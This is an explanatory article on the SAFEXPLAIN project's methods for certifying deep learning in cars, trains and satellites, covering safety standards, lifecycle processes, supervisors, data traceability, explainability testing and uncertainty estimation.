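# SAFEXPLAIN's methods for explainable and trustworthy deep learning in safety-critical systems

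## What SAFEXPLAIN built and what safety evidence must show

SAFEXPLAIN was a European research project that developed methods for using deep learning in cars, trains and satellites under the safety rules those industries already follow. Deep learning produces software from examples. For instance, engineers show a neural network many labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs match the labels. The project ran from 1 October 2022 to September 2025. The European Commission's grant record, CORDIS's *Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems*, shows that it was funded by Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. *SAFEXPLAIN*, a page by project partner AIKO, wrongly names the older Horizon 2020 programme.

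Six organisations took part in SAFEXPLAIN, and the project's launch announcement described their roles (SAFEXPLAIN, 2023). The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinated the work and supplied expertise in computing platforms. RISE, a Swedish research institute, covered AI. Ikerlan, a Spanish research centre, covered functional safety and led the railway use case. NavInfo Europe, in the Netherlands, led the automotive use case, and the Italian company AIKO led the space use case. The sixth partner, exida development, belongs to the exida group of functional safety companies.

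In the space case, a spacecraft approaches another satellite to dock, and a network estimates the target's position and orientation from camera images. The images are greyscale and mostly low-resolution, and SAFEXPLAIN's *Towards safely automating space mission operations* (2023) also mentions changing light, sensor noise and backgrounds that may include the Earth. The automotive case was assisted braking, according to insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025). The railway case was automatic train operation. According to SAFEXPLAIN's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains*, Ikerlan simulated the algorithms' inputs and outputs to avoid buying costly equipment, so the results depend on how closely the simulation matches a real train.

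### Functional safety and its standards

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on its electronics and software working correctly or failing safely. It covers a brake controller that ignores the pedal, but not a cracked brake disc.

How much evidence a function needs depends on its integrity level, which grades how reliable it must be. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels, each with a target failure rate. For a function in continuous use, the lowest level allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and the highest between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. Developers must show that random hardware faults stay within the target. They must also follow prescribed methods to keep design mistakes out of the software, because design mistakes have no wear-out rate to calculate in advance.

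ISO 26262 adapts this scheme to road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it, then use these ratings to assign a level from A to D. They write a safety goal for the hazard, break it down into hardware and software requirements, and test against every requirement. The standard also requires traceability, which means an assessor must be able to follow recorded links from each requirement to the design that implements it and the test that verifies it, and back.

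A car can also cause harm when nothing in it is broken. For example, low sun can blind a camera so that the car fails to detect a cyclist, even though the software works as designed. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers such cases. Developers must look for the conditions that trigger them, reduce known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones. exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025) provides a starting list for SAFEXPLAIN's three domains.

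All this material goes into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use includes an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system has to work, such as dry or wet roads in daylight at speeds between 10 and 80 km/h. Test results from those conditions are not evidence that the system is safe in snow at night.

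A trained network fits this scheme badly. *Safexplain* (Abella, Perez and colleagues, 2023), the project's founding paper, lists four gaps: explaining and tracing what a network does, matching it to functions with different safety demands, writing its code libraries to safety rules, and guaranteeing that it produces its output in time. The first is the most fundamental. An engineer can point to the lines of ordinary code that implement "brake when the gap closes too fast", but nobody can point to the weights that implement "recognise a pedestrian". Code coverage, the usual measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program, also loses most of its value. The code that runs a network is mainly loops of multiplication and addition, so a handful of images can exercise nearly every line and still reveal almost nothing about what the network has learnt.

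Pass/fail testing has a related problem. If a network finds the pedestrian in 9,990 of 10,000 test images, that proportion depends on which images the testers chose, and it doesn't give them a reason to expect a right answer on the next, slightly different image. Abella and colleagues describe deep learning as "data-dependent and stochastic", though "stochastic" applies more to training than to use, since a network with fixed weights gives nearly the same answer to the same image every time.

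In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) surveyed research, standards and law and concluded that formal proofs of safety are currently out of reach for systems this complex. They also noted that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular task, changes the weights, so validation of the earlier weights no longer applies. They propose treating a system's assumptions as contained in its data, and having developers check those assumptions both before and during use. Training data contain assumptions about the task, and test data contain assumptions about where the system will operate.

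Ullrich and colleagues found in November 2024 that automotive standards paid less attention than general AI standards to data and to the whole lifecycle. A month later ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles. It classes datasets, models, training processes and behaviour in operation as safety-relevant, alongside the software. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a provisional type of ISO document, but companies can already seek certification against it. TÜV Rheinland (2026), a German testing and certification company, announced its first such certification on 27 August 2026, for the management processes of a development centre at the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng.

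Cross-industry guidance is less binding. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), is a technical report, so it describes methods but imposes no requirements. In 2025 a joint ISO and IEC group was drafting a technical specification, TS 22440, to supply them. The German railway project safe.trAIn (2025) reported that no safety standard existed for AI-based perception in rail, and Petrucci (2025), in *Assuring AI/ML-Enabled Safety-Critical Software in the Space Domain*, found no universally accepted standard for validating such software in space. Train and satellite builders therefore still have to agree much of the safety argument with their assessors, whereas a carmaker can now ask an auditor to check its work against a published document.

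### The AI-FSM lifecycle

Functional safety management is the plan that sets which safety steps a team takes, in what order, and who checks them. Teams usually arrange the steps as a V, working down the left side from safety goals to requirements to detailed design, then up the right side, testing each level against its counterpart. SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024) is an annex to such a plan. A company keeps its existing process and adds steps for learning from data, which the V does not cover. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the project's official account of its first 18 months, divides the added steps into training and validation data, the training process, and inference (the use of the finished model in operation).

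The ordinary part of the V-model comes first. It must produce a safety goal, an integrity level, an operational design domain (ODD) and a requirement specific enough to test, because the later steps depend on them. For example, the data team can work out which images to collect from "Detect a standing adult at 40 metres, in rain, in at least a stated share of cases", but not from "Detect pedestrians reliably".

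In the data phase, the team turns that requirement into a specification for the datasets and then builds them. An assessor needs to see where each image came from, who labelled it, which conditions in the ODD it represents and which conditions have few images. The team must also keep the test images apart from the training images, because if frames from the same drive appear in both, the test measures memorisation rather than performance on new images.

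The training phase produces the weights and a record that would let someone else repeat the run: the data version, network design, training settings and random seed. It must also produce test results against the original requirement, broken down by condition, because a high average can hide consistent failure in one condition, such as rain.

Inference needs separate evidence because the model installed in the vehicle usually differs slightly from the trained one. Engineers often compress a network to fit a small computer, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits, and this can change its outputs. They must show that the installed version still meets the requirement, that it produces outputs within its deadline, and that the system responds sensibly when it does not. Development then continues on the right side of the V-model, with tests of the whole system.

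The aviation industry reached a similar design. EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, worked with the company Daedalean on a W-shaped process, which inserts data management, training and checks on both into the middle of the V. It includes independent verification of data and learning, which is useful when the team that collected the images is too ready to trust them.

SAFEXPLAIN's partners planned two reviews of their solutions, one by exida's certification experts and one by outside experts under contract. By March 2024, they reported that "relevant entities in the domain" had assessed the lifecycle positively. Their report to the Commission doesn't include these entities' names, criteria or findings. If exida was among them, part of the approval came from inside the consortium. The entities assessed a process for preparing data, training a model and running it. Their approval supports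 the claim that experts found the method reasonable, but it isn't evidence of any particular network's failure rate, since a team can follow a sound process and still produce a poor model. TÜV Rheinland's certificate for Dongfeng has the same limit because it covers management processes and not products, which TÜV Rheinland certifies separately.

### How much authority the network has

A safety pattern is a reference architecture that specifies how much authority the deep learning component has and which checks apply to it. SAFEXPLAIN's partners distinguished three degrees of authority: a network may give information that complements the safety system, intervene in how the system manages safety, or perform the safety function itself.

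Suppose a car has conventional software that reads a radar and brakes when a collision is close, and a camera and a neural network are added to recognise pedestrians. If the network is given the least responsibility, it only puts a label on the driver's display, and the radar software alone decides when to brake. A wrong label doesn't affect the braking, so the main evidence must show that the network cannot overwrite the braking software's memory or delay it on a shared processor. Accuracy still matters a little, because drivers may come to trust the display.

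Suppose the network can now request earlier braking when it detects a pedestrian whom the radar registers only weakly. If it misses the pedestrian, the car brakes as it would with radar alone, which engineers have already justified. The new danger is a false request at high speed with a lorry close behind. The designers therefore cap the braking that the network can request and add a supervisor, a component that monitors the network and blocks requests it classifies as doubtful. If the network makes dangerous false requests at a rate of λ per hour and the supervisor blocks a fraction c of them, the remaining rate is λ(1 − c). For example, if the network makes one such request per thousand hours and the supervisor blocks 99% of them, the remaining rate is one per hundred thousand hours.

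The figure for c also needs evidence. To claim with 95% confidence that a supervisor blocks at least 99% of dangerous requests, testers must present it with about 300 such requests and see it block them all. The requests must also result from the kinds of mistake the network makes on the road. A supervisor that catches every artificial fault may still miss errors caused by glare if the glare misleads the supervisor too.

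*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), a NASA talk, describes a familiar aviation pattern in which a monitor wraps a complex function and the system switches to an alternative when the monitor detects a violation. The talk lists difficulties including where to draw the boundary around the function and how to specify the monitor. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that under ISO 26262 the safety argument can rely on a monitor even when the network fails without warning, because the monitor detects the failure and puts the vehicle into a safe state. That works best where a safe state exists. A car about to hit someone has no readily available safe state, since both braking and not braking can injure people, so the argument then depends on how well the fallback performs.

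In the final case, there is no radar and the network alone decides when to brake. Misses and false alarms then both lead directly to harm, and the evidence has to cover the network's own failure rate across the whole ODD. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when T ≈ 3/λ. For a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, testers would need 30 million hours of representative driving without a dangerous failure, or a thousand cars driving day and night for almost three and a half years. They would have to start again if the network were retrained. Road testing alone cannot realistically show that the network meets such a target, so designers have a strong reason to limit its authority or add independent checks.

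SAFEXPLAIN's public demonstrations gave the AI the middle degree of authority. According to insideHPC, the AI in the docking demonstration influenced decisions but did not determine them alone. AIKO built the space case to follow what the project calls Safety Pattern 2, with redundancy, diagnostics and supervision.

### Three reasons to doubt a prediction

A supervisor can block a request based on trust checks, which the partners organised around three questions. The first is whether the input is unlike the training data. Such an input is called out-of-distribution, and the doubt it raises is called domain uncertainty. CORDIS gives the example of a dog walking into the scene when the system has learnt to identify only people.

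A model can be unreliable even when the input looks familiar. Two networks with the same design and training images can disagree about an ordinary pedestrian in an ordinary street, because the data allow more than one way of telling pedestrians from lamp posts. This doubt about which model is right is called epistemic uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty arises when the input itself doesn't contain enough information. The project gives the example of overlapping objects. When one person stands behind another, for instance, the camera may record too little to show where the first ends and the second begins.

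The right fix depends on the answer. A dog in the scene may mean that the team described the ODD too narrowly or collected the wrong images. More training data of the right kind often reduces disagreement between models. More training helps little with the hidden pedestrian, so the car needs a second sensor, a later frame or a lower speed.

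## Tracing the data and explaining the trained model

Engineers can compare their training images with the ODD to find some of the gaps before a train or car enters service. They extend the traceability links to datasets, training runs and models so that an assessor can check that work. The seminar report *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019) calls such links "the backbone evidence of the safety case".

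In ordinary software, traceability links connect requirements to lines of code. In *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), Borg, Englund and Duran asked where the links should end when no line of code implements the requirement. They suggested the training and test examples, a human-readable model of the neural network, or a "safety cage" around it. Englund later co-wrote SAFEXPLAIN's founding paper, and the project worked on all three.

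### Turning operating conditions into data requirements

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, works through the example of a network that detects traffic signs. One safety requirement is that the network must detect stop signs in the right place in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres. Hawkins translates this and two related requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which engineers can measure on a dataset. Because this score combines missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes, fewer false alarms could make up for more misses. The team must therefore also show that 0.90 is high enough to satisfy each original requirement.

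The network must reach that score across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage. The data requirements then call for images of every viable combination. These levels give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. If each could occur with all 43 sign classes, the team would have to cover 74,304 cases, but the example's dataset has only about 52,000 images. Many combinations are impossible or irrelevant, but the team has to say which ones it left out and why.

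In Hawkins's example, the check shows too few images of heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. An assessor should be able to tell which images are synthetic, because a model's success on them is weaker evidence that it will work in real rain than its success on real images.

*Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026) proposes a more formal check. A team describes the ODD as a set of scenarios, each combining the vehicle's motion, other moving objects and the surroundings, and assigns every recording to the scenarios it fits. In the simplest reading, a dataset is complete if every scenario has at least one recording, and has sufficient support if every scenario has at least n. For example, a railway team that distinguishes three light levels, three postures and two kinds of weather has 18 scenarios. It might have thousands of images for 17 of them but only four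 of someone lying on the track in rain at dusk. That dataset is complete, but if n is 500 it lacks sufficient support.

Rabe also proposes removing images that the ODD doesn't need. According to the paper's abstract, this preserves performance, but the paper leaves tests on three public driving datasets for future work.

These checks depend on a good list of scenarios. The scenario catalogue from exida Development describes how the intended function works in specific situations. A team can count the training images and tests that match each scenario or triggering condition, and a count of zero means there is a gap. The catalogue can't reveal gaps for situations that nobody thought of. *Workflows for safety engineers*, from the vehicle simulation and testing standards body ASAM, addresses those by starting with a logged incident. Engineers vary the incident's parameters to find which ones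 matter, add a scenario if the existing ones cannot reproduce the incident, and export the triggering condition. The team can then write a data requirement for that condition.

### One requirement from end to end

The entries below are invented for a train that must detect a person on the track at dusk. They show the records an assessor would follow and how each link between them can break.

| Record | Illustrative entry | A broken link |
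|---|---|---|
| Requirement | R12: detect at least 99% of people on the track within 200 metres, standing, walking or lying, at 3 to 400 lux | "Dusk" has no light range, so nobody can decide which images count |
| Data requirement | D12: 2,000 dusk images of at least 150 people, 500 of them showing someone lying down | The image labels say only "day" or "night" |
| Dataset version | v3.2, with the source, light level and labeller of each image | The training log says "v3", and the team has since deleted images |
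| Training run | Run 418: dataset v3.2, code version, settings and random seed | The log doesn't identify the weights that the run produced |
| Model | M418-c, compressed for the train's computer | The testers used M418, the uncompressed version |
| Test | T12: 298 of 300 people detected at dusk, none of them in the training data | The report gives one average for all light levels |

R12 uses a count of people because a percentage of frames can be misleading. A network that succeeds in 95% of frames might never detect one person in twenty.

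The day-and-night labels are an easy mistake to make. Hawkins's simplified list divides ambient light into normal, bright and dark, with no category for dusk. A railway team that copied it would label some dusk images "normal" and the rest "dark". The network could then pass the tests for both groups and still fail at dusk. An assessor could not trace R12 to matching images or trace the test results back to R12.

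A complete chain can still lead to weak evidence. With two misses among 300 people, the true miss rate could be as high as about 2.1% at 95% confidence, so T12 doesn't establish the 99% detection rate that R12 requires. To establish it, the team would need to test about 630 people with no more than two misses.

R12 also depends on a second function, which locates the track. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes a track detector from safe.trAIn that marks each pixel as track or not. If such a detector misses the rails in poor light, the system may detect a person on the track but place them safely beside it. R12 therefore needs links to the data and tests of both networks. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* also builds links in the opposite direction, from a known weakness of AI to goals for avoiding it, and then to requirements that engineers can verify with measurements.

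Images of people on railway tracks are hard to collect safely. For *RailGoerl24* (2025), researchers in Germany filmed actors, including a person lying on the tracks, a person with a child and someone in a kangaroo costume. The train always moved away from them. This has little effect on a network that processes one image at a time, but in a system that uses several frames to detect approach, people would appear to get smaller when they should get larger. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) describes other public datasets, including one with 22,302 annotated images for the person class and another with infrared, lidar and radar recordings. None of these datasets can support R12 until someone has recorded which images show dusk.

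*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) argues that teams must trace changes to the dataset because the data strongly influence training. A spreadsheet soon goes out of date, and *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), also linked to safe.trAIn, calls for a "consistency layer" that stores what every stage produces. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) shows how large the record becomes, with 34 linked artefacts in its complete, open safety case for the machine learning component of a pedestrian braking system. The system runs only in simulation, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

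SAFEXPLAIN's library DLETLIB, which covers the program around the network, gives deep learning software a strict layered structure so that developers can follow standards such as ISO 26262 and IEC 61508. SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released it within DLLib, a toolkit that also contains anomaly detectors and redundancy mechanisms for use in operation. With the layers, engineers can attach separate requirements and tests to, for example, the code that loads images and the code that runs the model. If the dusk test fails, they can check, before retraining anything, whether the loading code darkened the picture. The team must still keep its own data records and show that its finished component meets the standard.

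### What explanations add

Even good records of how a team produced a model don't show what the model learnt. For example, if most dusk images of people also contain a lit platform lamp, the network may come to depend on the lamp. Teams use explainable AI (XAI) methods to look for such problems. An early SAFEXPLAIN deliverable dealt with traceability and explainability together. According to CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI*, it covered AI specifications, an explainable architecture and the project's first arguments on both subjects.

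The project's explanation library is RISE's *EXPLib*, an open-source Python package with contributions from Ikerlan and AIKO. It bundles existing XAI methods with guidance on using their results in AI-FSM activities. It relies on many other open-source packages, and RISE warns that users are subject to those packages' licences and depend on their stability guarantees and security. A team that offers EXPLib's output as safety evidence should therefore record the version of every package used to produce it.

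HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements*, a webinar announcement, calls the project's approach "explainability by design", meaning that developers build explanations in from the start. Each phase of AI-FSM calls for a different kind:

- **Data:** methods that retrieve similar images can reveal near-duplicates in the training and test sets, or show that all the dusk images come from one station.
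- **Training:** attribution methods highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, which could expose the platform lamp.
- **Verification:** counterfactual explanations state what change would alter the output. If removing a reflective vest makes a detection disappear, testers know to try people in dark clothes.
- **Operation:** the system needs a quick warning that a prediction may be wrong. A simple surrogate model can provide one, and slower methods can help investigators after an incident.

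EASA similarly separates explanations for development and post-operation analysis from those used during operation. *Output Type Before Quality* (2026) derives 19 criteria from safety standards and related guidance and assigns them to seven lifecycle stages. For instance, runtime monitoring requires real-time anomaly signals, while incident investigation requires a method that attributes a fault afterwards. A heat map that takes a minute to compute is too slow for runtime monitoring, however accurate it is.

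### Attributing a detection to parts of an image

D-RISE is an attribution method for object detectors, the networks that draw a labelled box around each object. It needs only the detector's inputs and outputs, so engineers can use it on a supplier's model without seeing the weights.

The engineer first chooses a detection to explain, such as the box around a person at dusk. A program makes several thousand copies of the image, hides a different random pattern of patches in each, and runs the detector on every copy. In each copy's output it finds the box most similar to the original, using the score

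w = overlap × class match × confidence.

Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Class match compares the probabilities the detector assigns to "person", "signal" and so on, and confidence is the detector's score for the presence of any object. The value of w is near 1 if the detection remained after masking and near 0 if it disappeared. The program then adds the masks, weighting the visible part of each by its w, to produce a heat map. A pixel ranks highly on the map if the detection tended to remain when that pixel was visible.

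The map supports only the claim that, for this model and image, hiding the highlighted regions weakens this detection more than hiding other regions does. The engineer can't tell from it whether a coat's shape or its texture mattered. To claim that the network generally relies on people and not on lamps, the team would have to make maps for a planned sample of images and count how often a lamp ranks highly.

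### A surrogate made of readable rules

A surrogate is a simpler model that approximates or checks a deep network using features a person can inspect. DLLib includes one, which SAFEXPLAIN describes as "a lightweight, feature-driven alternative to deep detectors". *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) presents a related method that learns readable rules about when a perception network is likely to fail.

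The method needs records of how the network behaved under known conditions, such as whether it detected a person at a given distance and light level. A learning procedure turns these records into rules such as "if the light is dim and the person is far away, perception is unreliable". The rules are fuzzy, so words like "dim" apply by degrees. In an invented example, 50 lux might count as dim to degree 0.7, and 150 metres as far away to degree 0.6. Under a common convention, the whole rule then applies to degree 0.6, the smaller of the two.

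Engineers can compare these rules with the ODD and then exclude dim, distant cases or slow the train in them. The 2025 paper similarly uses its rules in an automated driving case study to identify suitable operating conditions and support a safety case for one driving function. The rules can also run as a monitor during operation.

Such a surrogate supports the claim that the network performed reliably in test cases that met stated conditions. It doesn't explain how the network recognises a person, since the rules describe the network's results and not its calculations. Engineers also need to check the rules on new data, and their overall accuracy is a poor measure. If the network misses 2% of people, a surrogate that always predicts success will be right 98% of the time without predicting any of the misses. A better measure is the share of misses that the rules predicted, together with the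 number of false warnings.

### Testing whether an explanation is true

Engineers can test a heat map by hiding the regions it ranks highest and running the detector again. If the map is right, the detection score should fall further than when they hide random regions of the same size. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) defines D-Deletion, a version of this test for detectors. It uses D-RISE's similarity score to follow one object, because an image may contain several people and the detector might still find another one.

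Suppose a person fills 8% of an image and the tester hides a quarter of that area, or 2% of the image. These numbers are illustrative:

| What the tester hides | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
| The 2% that the map ranks highest | 0.35 |
| A random 2% of the image, average of 50 tries | 0.88 |
| A random 2% of the image, all of it on the person, average of 50 tries | 0.70 |

The map easily beats random masking over the whole image, but so would any map that highlighted the person. The comparison with patches on the person is a harder test, and it shows that the map identifies the parts that matter most. If hiding the top-ranked regions had given 0.71, the engineers would have learned only that the detector was using the person somehow.

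Blank patches make a picture look unlike the training data, which may confuse the detector and lower the score. Random patches of the same shape help to control for this. The test also favours D-RISE, which builds its maps by masking. A separate check is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones and make the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learnt. Hedström et al. (2022) provide *Quantus*, a toolkit of measures for testing explanations, but warn that quantitative evaluation is itself "far from fault-proof".

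Critics of XAI argue that a plausible explanation may have little to do with how the model reaches its output. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, cite published evidence that a malicious developer can produce almost any explanation, even with established methods. For example, many methods feed altered inputs to a model, so a developer can build a model that recognises those inputs and behaves well only on them. They also cite work by Krishna and others on the "disagreement problem", which can mislead honest teams too, because different methods give different explanations of the same prediction and nobody can tell which is right.

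Defenders reply that XAI does find real errors. This is a good reason to use it in development, where a wrong explanation does little harm. If a map highlights the platform lamp, engineers can photograph people away from the lamp and see whether the network misses them. That test provides the evidence, so the map's accuracy matters little. A map that highlights the person is less useful, because it gives engineers nothing to follow up and may make them too confident.

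### What experts say about certification

In 2023, SAFEXPLAIN suggested that explanations might help to show certification authorities that AI-based sensors are properly trained. Fresz and colleagues asked 15 experts in AI, explainability and certification the more general question of whether explanations could help with certifying AI. They held the interviews by video call between January and March 2024, ten in German and five in English. They excluded two other interviews because the interviewees lacked the expertise. Two coders analysed the transcripts. The researchers found the experts through their own networks, and all of them came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland.

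All 15 interviewees considered explainability important, but most said developers rarely make it part of their standard process. The interviewees had used explainable AI (XAI) successfully to find errors, check whether a model was plausible and understand data. Projects failed when the intended users couldn't understand the explanations, when experts had no time to study them, or when a method gave different results on repeated runs. Many teams chose SHAP, a popular attribution method, because it was easy to use, even though they doubted its reliability.

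The experts split into two groups on certification. One expected XAI to play a minor role, because certifiers could set performance thresholds instead or because explanations of complex systems would never be robust enough. The other, which included many who had used XAI successfully, wanted it as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Almost everyone agreed that explainability either cannot be measured or would need user studies. Fresz and colleagues expected no new findings from more interviews because opinions had converged. That seems too confident for a small sample from their own networks, though the experts' doubts about measurement are consistent with the problems with masking tests.

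Two interviewees pointed out that certifiers currently check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard and assume that the evidence is correct. But an XAI method can produce incorrect evidence without anyone intending it. Either the manufacturer must guarantee that its heat maps are right, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible with current methods, or certifiers must learn enough about XAI to check how the manufacturer made them.

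## Estimating uncertainty and rejecting doubtful predictions

Explanations mostly help engineers before a system enters service or after an incident. During operation, a car or train needs an estimate of how far to trust each prediction and a rule for handling doubtful ones. SAFEXPLAIN's researchers worked on both. They started from a formula that links domain, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023) set out in *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty*.

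### One formula for three kinds of doubt

Suppose a network has learnt from inputs X and their correct answers Y, such as dusk images labelled by whether a person is on the track. It then receives a new image x*, whose correct answer y* is not yet known. The formula describes p(x*, y* | X, Y), the probability of that image and that answer together, given the training data.

The chain rule of probability splits this into the probability of the image and the probability of the answer once the image is known:

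p(x*, y* | X, Y) = p(x* | X) · p(y* | x*, X, Y)

The first factor omits Y, on the assumption that the old labels carry no information about which images will turn up. For the second factor, many models M could fit the same training data. Averaging their answers, with more weight on the more plausible models, gives the full formula:

p(x*, y* | X, Y) = p(x* | X) ∫ p(M | x*, X, Y) p(y* | x*, X, Y, M) dM

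Each factor corresponds to one kind of uncertainty. The likely causes in this table come from Brando and colleagues, and the remedies follow from those causes.

| Factor | Uncertainty | How engineers estimate it | Likely cause if it dominates | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(x* \| X) | Domain | Model how common different inputs are in the training data, then look up the new one | Conditions have changed since training | Check the ODD and collect data from the new conditions |
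| p(M \| x*, X, Y) | Epistemic | Train several models and measure how much their predictions differ | The chosen family of models is too restrictive or biased | Try other network designs, or add data that would settle the disagreement |
| p(y* \| x*, X, Y, M) | Aleatoric | Train the model to output a distribution over answers | The input omits something relevant | Add a sensor or wait for a clearer frame |

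The formula leaves out noise in the input, which Brando and colleagues treat as negligible. That may be reasonable for a camera in daylight, but it is doubtful at dusk. Sensor noise is also a known difficulty in the project's docking case. A team could test the assumption by photographing the same scene repeatedly and measuring how much the predictions vary.

The paper's example also shows a weakness of ensembles, which are groups of models trained for the same task. The example has one input variable, with few training points between 0.2 and 0.4. The ensemble's members still give similar predictions in that range because the points on either side suggest an obvious curve. The members might disagree more on inputs as complex as images, but this isn't guaranteed, so agreement within an ensemble can't replace a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs.

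Brando and colleagues suggest using the combined value to decide when a person should intervene. However, a single value doesn't show the cause of the doubt. Suppose engineers scale the domain factor and the confidence in the answer from 0 to 1. An unfamiliar image with a confident answer might score 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and a familiar image with a doubtful answer might score 0.9 × 0.1, which is also 0.09. Slowing the train might be reasonable in both cases, but engineers couldn't tell from the score which remedy to choose.

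### Separating disagreement from ambiguity

The integral hides a cause too, because it averages over the models. The usual way to recover it is with entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the possible answers:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fully certain prediction has an entropy of 0 bits, and a 50/50 prediction between two options has 1 bit. In the standard split, the total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the models' individual entropies, and the epistemic part is the remainder.

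In this illustration, two models estimate the probabilities of "person" and "no person":

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 98/2 | 2/98 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0.14 bits | 0.86 bits |

The 0.14 comes from −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02. A supervisor that used only the average would treat the two images alike, even though both models give ambiguous predictions for the first image and almost certain but contradictory predictions for the second, where one of them must be wrong.

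The epistemic part of this popular split can be misleading. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that uncertainty about the model should be greatest when the system knows nothing, meaning that every probability of "person" from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. The formula gives only about 0.28 bits in that case, but a full bit when the system knows much more, namely that the true probability is either 0 or 100%. They also point out that the computation needed for training usually limits ensembles to five to ten networks, too few to represent all the plausible models.

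A small ensemble also restricts which results are possible. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that with N models, the aleatoric and epistemic parts cannot vary independently when the aleatoric part is below 1/N bits. For five models the limit is 0.2 bits, and a single 98/2 prediction has an entropy of only 0.14 bits. When the average prediction is very confident, the epistemic part must be smaller than the aleatoric part, whatever the real reason for doubt. Engineers who choose a remedy according to which part is larger would then always choose the one for aleatoric uncertainty.

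Christensen and colleagues also trained networks of about 4 to 41 million parameters on two standard sets of small images. The epistemic share of total uncertainty fell as the networks grew, to about 20% for the largest. An epistemic threshold chosen for a small network may therefore be far too high for its larger replacement. But the larger networks were better at detecting unfamiliar classes, so their estimates still contained useful information. The aleatoric estimate also often detected unfamiliar classes better than the epistemic one did, which is the opposite of what the names suggest.

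In other tests, the two estimates were hard to tell apart. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a benchmark in which their rank correlation was at least 0.88 (1 would mean identical rankings) on one of the same image sets. Some correlation is natural because ambiguous images are often rare in the training data, but 0.88 is high enough that a team should test whether its two estimates support different decisions.

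One promising approach is to train separate parts of the network for the two estimates. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reports that this makes the estimates much less correlated on five benchmarks, without a loss of accuracy. In its design, one part learns from the model's errors and the other from lasting ambiguity in the labels. A railway team would therefore need several people to label each dusk image, so that their disagreements could show which images are ambiguous.

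### Adding uncertainty to an existing network

Training an ensemble takes a lot of computation, and a supplier may deliver only one finished network. *Retrospective Uncertainties for Deep Models using Vine Copulas* (Tagasovska, Ozdemir and Brando, 2023) presents a method for adding estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to such a network without changing its predictions.

A copula describes how variables depend on one another, separately from how each behaves alone. For two variables, the joint density is

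f(x₁, x₂) = f₁(x₁) · f₂(x₂) · c(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂))

where f₁ and f₂ are the variables' own densities, F₁ and F₂ are their cumulative distributions, and c is the copula. A vine copula extends this to many variables by combining pairs, some of them considered after accounting for other variables. With d variables there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs.

The method works in five steps:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the values in its last hidden layer, the layer just before the output.
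2. Fit a vine copula to those values together with the correct answers.
3. Draw artificial examples from the vine and retrain copies of the network's last layers on them. Repeat this 10 to 15 times, as in the two main experiments.
4. Use the spread of the copies' predictions to calculate a confidence interval, the epistemic estimate.
5. For each new input, use the vine to find the range that should contain the middle 95% of answers. This prediction interval is the aleatoric estimate.

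In one experiment, a network predicted the nightly prices of 36,367 flats in Barcelona. Each method's intervals were meant to contain 95% of the true prices, and narrower intervals are more useful if they meet that target. On the test data, the vine's intervals contained 95% of the prices and were €191 wide on average. An ensemble's intervals contained 98% but were €469 wide on average, and two other common methods reached 99% with even wider intervals.

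Leaving out doubtful predictions also reduced the average error on the Barcelona data. Keeping only the 80% of predictions that the vine rated most certain gave an average error of €18. A perfect ranking would have given €14, and every other method gave more than €25.

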